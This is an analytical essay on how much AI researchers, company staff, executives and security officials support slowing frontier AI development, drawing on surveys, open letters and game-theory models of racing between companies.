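Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. If so, concern should rise as more researchers learn the arguments, and support for slowing might rise as well. But the correlation between familiarity and concern would look the same if worried people were more likely to seek out the research.

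The ten safety researchers could account for most of the correlation. They chose a career in the subject, so they know its vocabulary, and they were far less likely than the others to think people overstate the risks. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's five-point familiarity scale, and scores typically varied by about 1.3 points, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

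Field's study also included an experiment to test the idea that knowledge causes concern. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and asked for their views before and after reading it. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. The reading also took less than five minutes, and years of study could still have an effect.

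Some participants understood the argument and rejected it. One complained that the text would "extrapolate naively" from a graph, and another compared it to futurists' old predictions based on the growth in computer chips. Knowing the literature better might not change their minds.

Grace and colleagues warn of the same problem of cause and effect, since people may think about superhuman machines because they are already worried about them. In their survey, participants who had thought a lot about such machines gave a median chance of extinction or something similar of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another the same group's median was 5%. These figures cannot both be right, so the size of the link between thought and worry is unclear.

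The belief that existing methods could produce AGI may also explain both knowledge of AI safety and concern about it, because it gives people a reason to worry and to read about the subject. The safety researchers in Field's survey were much more likely than the academics to hold this belief.

Field's participants who wanted AGI delayed tended to doubt that people could control it. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Participants' views on whether AGI was too far away to worry about barely correlated with when they wanted it (0.09). Seventy-seven percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet about half the sample wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible.

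### A better way to ask

A survey that measured support for slowing would name a policy, who must follow it and for how long. One such question, about kind 4, is "Should governments stop companies from training AI systems more capable than today's best for the next two years, if the United States and China both stop and can check on each other?" A random half of participants could see the question without the condition about China, which would make it kind 5, and comparing the two halves' answers would show how much the condition matters. Separate questions could cover the other kinds of restraint. All of these questions should come before any about extinction and include "unsure" as an option, and some participants should first read about the possible harms of a pause, such as a two-year delay to new medicines.

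The organisers should invite conference authors, frontier company staff and safety specialists from separate lists and publish a result for each group. They should also follow up with some of the people who did not answer. AI Impacts has suggested paying some participants much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. If a team offered $300 each to 500 randomly chosen non-respondents and 60% took part, the payments would total $90,000, a little less than the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts says it spends on paying participants. With a first response rate of 15%, this would reduce the share of invited researchers whose views are unknown from 85% to 34%. Apart from sampling error, the gap between the lowest and highest possible levels of support would also narrow from 85 to 34 percentage points.

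## Public statements by scientists and AI company staff

Only two of the five best-known public statements on advanced AI since 2023 call for developers to stop building it. The Future of Life Institute published both, the pause letter in March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Leaders of frontier companies have been more willing to sign statements that do not ask them to stop their own work. Sam Altman did not sign the pause letter and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Two months after the letter, he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

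The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said it wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears and to show how many shared them. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the group organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which condemned the company.

The signature counts below come from the websites of the Future of Life Institute and *Pacing the Frontier*, except the count for the November statement. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that the statement had about 430 signatures a day after its release.

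| Statement | What the signatories ask for | Who signed | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | 4 (slowing jointly), possibly 5 (pausing without waiting for rivals) |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Hundreds, including Geoffrey Hinton, Altman and Hassabis | None |
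| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 people, including Bengio and Hinton | 6 (superintelligence ban) |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government helps to develop tools for slowing AI | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | 3 (building the tools to slow later) |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | People reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | About 430 people, including Steven Pinker and Judea Pearl | None |

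Someone who signed the extinction statement could support any of the six kinds of restraint, or none. Altman signed it and went on building more powerful models. Many researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

The Statement on Superintelligence has by far the most signatures, but members of the public could sign it, so the total is weak evidence of support among AI researchers. The early signatories Hardin lists include the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, was among those who objected that the signatories had not explained how a ban would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a broad statement of agreement gives people a reason to work out the details. By July 2026 Ball was head of strategic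 futures at OpenAI, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Consistent with his earlier objection, he said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that "we need a plan" for carrying one out.

### What the company employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the systems, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination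 to pace automated research*.

The US government could grant this request, by paying for research on chip tracking and agreeing inspection rules with China, while every frontier company went on training models as fast as before. The employees say only that society "may need the option to buy time". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause".

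Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter's wording was far too soft. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed with him on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. If so, the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many employees would support stopping.

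The signatories' comments suggest that Wildeford was right about most of them but not all. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July 2026, the day of publication, has 1,134 signatures and 70 comments. Only about four commenters plainly call for a slowdown soon, though a generous reading might raise that to about eight. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, is "quite afraid of all paths" that do not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a joint slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", and wants to prepare for either.

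Others signed with nearly opposite views of the current situation. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, calls pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that careless pacing "could do more harm than good" and signed because he would rather see a researched plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government gets involved. Grace Atwood of Anthropic defines slowing down as moving effort into safety research without reducing the pace of research. All of them support kind 3, and Clyde and a few others also support kind 4. Only 6% of the signatories had commented by then, so the views of the rest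 are mostly unknown.

Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed after 28 July. Neither Sam Altman nor Demis Hassabis is among the senior people at the head of the list, and thezvi noted that xAI was absent.

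### What share of the staff signed

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the signatures on 28 July with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. thezvi reprinted his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
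| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's totals include lawyers and sales staff, who may have had less reason to sign. If half of Anthropic's employees did technical work and every signatory came from that half, about 20% of its technical staff would have signed. The Google figure is probably too high, because Trask counted every signatory who gave Google as their employer, including at least one person at Google Cloud, but divided by DeepMind's staff alone.

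Trask also counted the signatures on the first day, before many employees could have thought about the statement. The later signatures change little, because even if all 1,386 signatories worked at these three companies, they would make up only 5.3% of the staff. Most employees did not sign, but this does not mean that they disagreed, since some will not have seen the statement and others may never sign anything. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than average, according to thezvi, who suspects that the organisers focused on them.

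Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's. Both companies endorsed the statement, so official approval can't explain the gap. Anthropic may attract people who already worry about AI, or the organisers may have known more people there.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic signatories, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within two days the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

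The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He thought this because researchers who see the dangers keep working, believing that a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

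Several researchers publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, who is outside the company but co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

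They agreed with Coxon about the danger, but not necessarily with everything else he wrote. Coxon accused Anthropic of irresponsibility, while Hubinger said it was "trying its best" and stayed at the company. These remarks contain no proposal for what a company or government should do, so they fall under none of the six kinds of restraint. Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave readers "unsure what to do next". The best evidence of what Coxon and Hubinger want is still *Pacing the Frontier*, which both had signed in July.

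The 10% figure is one person's estimate of something that has never happened. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some close to zero because they do not think the field is heading for that kind of jump in ability.

Anthropic later told City AM that the industry should find a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace how it releases powerful models (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). This is a narrower aim than pacing development, because a company could withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one.

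### Whether company staff gain from alarm

Some critics think warnings from inside the companies are a form of advertising. They say OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations, and invite regulation that only the largest companies could easily comply with. Axios reported this objection alongside Coxon's resignation and replied that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several months. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and people who are sincerely afraid can also have a financial motive.

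The objection is most convincing when critics apply it to executives. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic stated in its share sale filing that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

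Coxon's case is harder to explain as an attempt to profit from exaggerating what AI can do. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he isn't free of financial interests, but if profit had been his aim, staying another two months would have been the obvious way to pursue it.

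Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* stand to lose money from a slowdown, because the value of their shares depends on rapid growth. This weakens the charge of self-interest, but the point is easy to overstate. About three quarters of the signatories as of 28 July worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which both endorsed the statement and would lose nothing from the request for now. The 253 signatories at Google and Meta are better evidence against self-interest, since thezvi reported no endorsement from either employer. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name, with no obvious benefit to himself, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

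The charge about regulation is more plausible for some kinds of restraint than for others. Safety paperwork (kind 1) costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, so a market leader could plausibly welcome it. A joint slowdown (kind 4) would hold back the leaders first and give trailing companies time to catch up, though it might also prevent them from overtaking. Some signatories share the critics' worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he is "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

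### What a signature is evidence of

In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few thought a pause unrealistic or even the wrong step. Most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of the letter.

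Some of the interviewees wanted a pause without expecting one. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought a pause would be "a particularly wise decision" and hoped the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Others signed to draw attention to the issue. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Everyone who contributed agreed that unrestrained speed was probably wrong for the time. Signing reliably indicated that these people thought AI was moving too fast, but not that they supported the policy in the letter. The sample is small, and the quarter of signatories who replied may have been the ones with reservations to explain.

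Signature counts can be unreliable. Someone maliciously added false names to the pause letter before its launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and the institute then tightened its checks. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had passed 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's website now shows 31,810. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July, 267 did so anonymously. They risked much less of their reputation, though some may have withheld their names because they feared for their jobs.

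People who want opposite things could all sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text, because it criticises one company's conduct and proposes no limit on AI. The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, the heads of PauseAI's American and global organisations, who campaign to stop frontier development, and Thomas Dietterich, the critic of AI Impacts' survey questions. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything".

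Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, went further in his own remarks, saying that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive" for recursive self-improvement and push for laws that make its competitors stop as well. This is close to kind 5, since Anthropic would stop first. Aguirre's view comes from these remarks, not from the statement he signed, and Verdon's signature on that statement certainly does not show that Verdon shares it.

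When the pause letter appeared, The Decoder named three DeepMind researchers among its signatories. Three years later, 191 Google employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by its first day. Concern among staff has probably grown, but the later statement was also a much easier request to support, and employees were signing it alongside their colleagues and bosses.

### Researchers who reject slowing

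Some researchers reject a slowdown because they doubt that the danger is close. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport answered Coxon by recalling a false alarm from 2023, when he heard of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The example is a good reason not to trust a forecast just because an insider made it. It is weaker evidence about how close the danger is in 2026, when AI systems write most of Anthropic's code and Anthropic tells investors that AI may soon speed up its research dramatically.

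Luke Drago of Thinking Machines and Brandon Houghton of OpenAI object to particular kinds of slowdown, and both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in the hope of better designs. Drago wrote that many proposals for a pause "concentrate power" by putting control of AI into a few hands. Houghton fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use, where fewer outsiders could examine them. A proposal that covered systems used only inside companies would address Houghton's concern. Drago's is harder to address, because any body strong enough to stop all the leading developers would have a great deal of power.

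An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy also signed but is "not in favor of stopping". Viemccoy wants AI to help eliminate death and disease, objects to delaying those benefits, and fears a pause that never ends because regulators keep adding conditions that nobody can meet. This argument applies most strongly to an open-ended halt and less strongly to a pause with a fixed end, although governments could always extend one.

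A commenter whom thezvi quotes, named only as Nick, now thinks that six extra months "might decide how this goes", because he has seen how much AI agents have sped up the best safety researchers he knows. He used to believe that a delay would achieve nothing, and pointed out that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have made no difference. His reasoning favours a pause that stops companies from building stronger models but lets safety researchers keep using the ones they have.

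## Support that depends on rivals slowing too

A company leader can want the whole field to slow down and still push their own staff to work faster. A company that slowed alone could lose its customers and do little to reduce the danger, because a rival might build the same system a few months later. Such a leader would slow down if rivals did too (kind 4), whereas a danger would trigger a conditional pause (kind 2).

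Surveys can misrepresent support that depends on rivals slowing too. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 20 want their company to slow whatever its rivals do, 50 want it to slow only if rivals do too, and 30 don't want it to slow at all. If they are asked whether their company should slow down, and the 50 assume that rivals will carry on, 20% will say yes. If they are asked whether all companies should slow together, 70% will say yes. AI Impacts' 2023 question was about all projects slowing together, so the 34.7% who preferred slower progress may include many who would oppose slowing alone.

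### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In both, two companies each decide whether to slow or race, and a higher number means an outcome the company prefers.

| What the company and its rival do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 4 | 4 |
| The company races while the rival slows | 3 | 5 |
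| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The company slows while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing yields an average of 4p in both games. In the assurance game, racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better only if p is more than two thirds. A company that puts the chance at 60% should race, because racing yields an average of 2.6 and slowing yields 2.4. It could still truthfully say that it wants everyone to slow, because that is its best outcome.

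In the prisoner's dilemma, if a company's rival slows with probability p, the company's expected payoff is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, from racing and 4p from slowing. Slowing would be better only if p were more than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company that is certain its rival will slow gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing.

Trust can solve an assurance game, and anything that makes slowing alone less harmful to the side that does it reduces the trust required. If slowing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. An exit clause could have this effect. Finke recommends letting a country leave a treaty at four months' notice, so that it could restart before an outsider finished building a rival data centre.

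In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing unless racing is penalized. If a law cut the payoff of any company that raced by more than 1 point, matching a rival's slowdown would become the better choice. The penalty might be weak between countries. Finke assumes that signatories could not shut down each other's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slows alone risks defeat. But slowing alone is also the worst outcome in a stag hunt. The position is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would still want to race when it knew that its rivals had slowed.

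The most direct evidence of whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would be their private forecasts of what they would gain by overtaking a paused rival, but outsiders rarely see these. The answer also depends on how long a lead lasts. A company that races while others pause gains little if they catch up within months, but it could gain a great deal if recursive self-improvement makes its lead permanent. The most visible evidence is how companies react when one of them slows and lets others verify it. In an assurance game they would slow too, and in a prisoner's dilemma they would take advantage by racing ahead. A company's request for binding rules on everyone is much weaker evidence, because players in both games prefer everyone slowing to everyone racing.

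### Conitzer's analysis

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attended an October 2026 meeting on AI safety where some people described recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma and others disagreed. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) shows that whether it is one depends on how large the danger is and whether a second project adds to the danger.

In Conitzer's model, each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings that player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. If the damage adds up, two projects cost each player 2r, and there are three cases:

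- With r at 1/4, both players start and both gain.
- With r at 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both end up at −1/2, when they would have had 0 if neither had started.
- With r at 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player, because it costs that player more than it brings.

Conitzer then supposes that a second project adds nothing to the risk, perhaps because such projects either always end humanity or never do. If r is 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A player who abstains gets 0 if the other abstains and −3/2 if the other starts. This is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game.

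These payoffs produce the same two-thirds threshold as the first example. When r is above 1, the threshold in this version is 1/r, so a player who fears greater damage needs less trust. Someone who thought the expected damage was ten times the benefit should abstain if the rival had even an 11% chance of abstaining. On this model, it is therefore hard to explain why leaders who warn of human extinction would want near certainty about their rivals before slowing, unless they think the expected damage is fairly small or the benefits enormous. If each player's damage adds to the total and r is above 1, they should slow without waiting for rivals.

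Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants in a house that may be so flammable that one candle could burn it down. Neither tenant would light a candle if they lived there alone, but once one does, the other loses nothing more by lighting one too. Conitzer thinks tenants could drift into this situation out of habit, after years of lighting small, harmless candles, and that AI companies may have done something similar.

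The model leaves out a lot, including that companies do not press a single button and that some attempts at recursive self-improvement will go nowhere. Conitzer thinks the truth about whether risks add up probably lies between the two extremes, and doubts that anyone understands the danger well enough to quantify it.

### What company leaders said, and on what terms

Speaking together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said they would prefer slower progress, but that slowing down would take coordination with rivals. In an essay the next week, Amodei called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

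Anthropic's June essay made a more definite offer to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Calls for Coordinated Industry Pause on Frontier AI Development* (2026), the company wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic rejected stopping alone because that "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion it wanted (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This argument resembles Conitzer's second version, in which the danger stays the same if one player drops out.

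In July, Sam Altman tied the need to pace AI more to its capabilities than to rivals' actions. He told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI "as the models get more capable", according to Axios. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for anyone else.

In September Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing, "potentially alongside other labs", as The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) puts it. That wording means OpenAI might slow by itself. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarised the same Bloomberg report but left out "potentially", which makes the offer depend on other labs.

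*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the next day, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democracies agree on together, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

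Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that he also ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be easiest, followed by joint testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause.

Other leaders soon responded. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their positions:

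| Leader | Joint slowdown? | Terms or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | For | Progress stays rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | For | Competitors should test each other's models |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For | The details need work; he wants a standards body, probably paid for by industry |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | For | A handful of companies must not control it |
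| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company should set its own safe pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces are enough |

None of the four supporters said how much they would slow down. Zuckerberg's refusal also weakens their support, because Meta builds advanced models, and anyone who will slow down only if every major developer does need not do so while Meta stays out.

By November Amodei had narrowed what he would accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if those states verifiably stopped too, but the other two would. He conditionally supports a joint slowdown but seems to oppose a general pause even if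 rivals agreed to one. That is hard to reconcile with his company's offer in June, unless he still accepts a short pause.

### A pledge for researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that employees pledge to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months, once at least N employees at every frontier company have signed. It leaves K and N open and suggests counting seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

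The organisers would first survey employees to find out which version they might sign. They would then build a secure website and check that each signatory worked where they claimed to. The site would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the company, and would publish signatories' names only if the pledge took effect.

This design suits an assurance game, because nobody has to stop until enough colleagues have promised to. It is weaker in a prisoner's dilemma, where a researcher might prefer to keep working and get ahead while the others stopped. Publishing the names would at least embarrass anyone who broke their word.

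The survey faces serious practical obstacles. Checking a signatory's work email address could alert their employer, and the proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to do it. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas, which tie foreign workers to a US employer, would then have 60 days to find another employer. Chinese researchers might attract government scrutiny. The survey would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university.

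Requiring every company to reach the target makes success much less likely. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching it, the chance that all seven would do so is only 21% (0.8^7). Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33%, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

A walkout might not slow progress much either. One commenter on the proposal argued that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but accepted that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. The author was looking for feedback and for someone else to run the project, so there are no signatures yet to show support. Signed pledges would be stronger evidence of support than names on an open letter, because the researchers would be risking their income.

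### Whether conditional support is sincere

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap", on 3 September 2026. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic had signed enormous contracts for computing power and was preparing to go public. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Karpf added in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

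The companies reply that competition explains both their racing and their wish to slow. The assurance game partly supports them. A company that sincerely wants to slow will still race if it sees a 60% chance of its rival slowing, and an insincere company will race too, so investment and new releases are weak evidence of which companies are sincere.

How a company treats measures that would also bind its rivals is more revealing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Fear of falling behind doesn't explain these efforts well, because audits would also apply to competitors and could help companies check on each other. OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to particular bills, and it says it supports national testing and independent assessment.

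Critics also distrust the companies' request for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse". Altman has weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI need not wait for one before working on safety.

Small steps that a company takes alone also help show whether its support is sincere, because a sincere supporter should be willing to slow down when it has little to lose. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier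 model before using it for research on stronger ones.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise "lame". He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous AI is six generations of models away, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Amodei would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to observe it too, as a conditional supporter would. But because the promised wait is so short, Anthropic also gave up little by making the promise, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

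Altman published his own post within hours. He asked for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI had already postponed its share sale. The delay may prove expensive, but a company can delay a sale without slowing its research.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. If OpenAI and Google respond to Anthropic's six-week delay by delaying their own next models by a similar amount, that would be some evidence of an assurance game. If they speed up to take the lead, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Six weeks may be too short for outsiders to notice either response.

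## National security officials and the race with China

AI companies say they cannot slow down because of their rivals, and American officials say the same about China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side in talks with China about AI. On 8 September 2026 he said that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Eight days later Axios reported that the Trump administration had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to pace or slow development.

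Security officials who answer questions anonymously are more divided, and many of them think the risks are already too high.

### The survey of 111 security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Of those, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

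The institute recruited people through its professional contacts, asked them to suggest others and offered each $150. About 32% of the 350 people invited took part. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue, so security staff as a whole are probably less worried than these results suggest.

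Respondents' median best guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never follow. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) wrongly presents the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.

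The best-known result is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents chose a range of probabilities for each, and only 56 gave a definite answer to both. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61% is therefore the 34 people in the first two groups, or 31% of the whole sample.

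The result covers more than losing control of AI, since a catastrophe in which terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon would seem to count too. Respondents were very worried about this kind of misuse, and 72% ranked it among the top three threats from AI to US national security. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, nevertheless described the result at the launch event as being about loss of control.

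### What they said about speed and limits

The institute's report mentions no question about pausing frontier AI, capping the size of training runs or slowing down jointly with China. It does not reproduce the questionnaire, so the institute could have asked such a question and left out the answers, but nothing suggests that it did.

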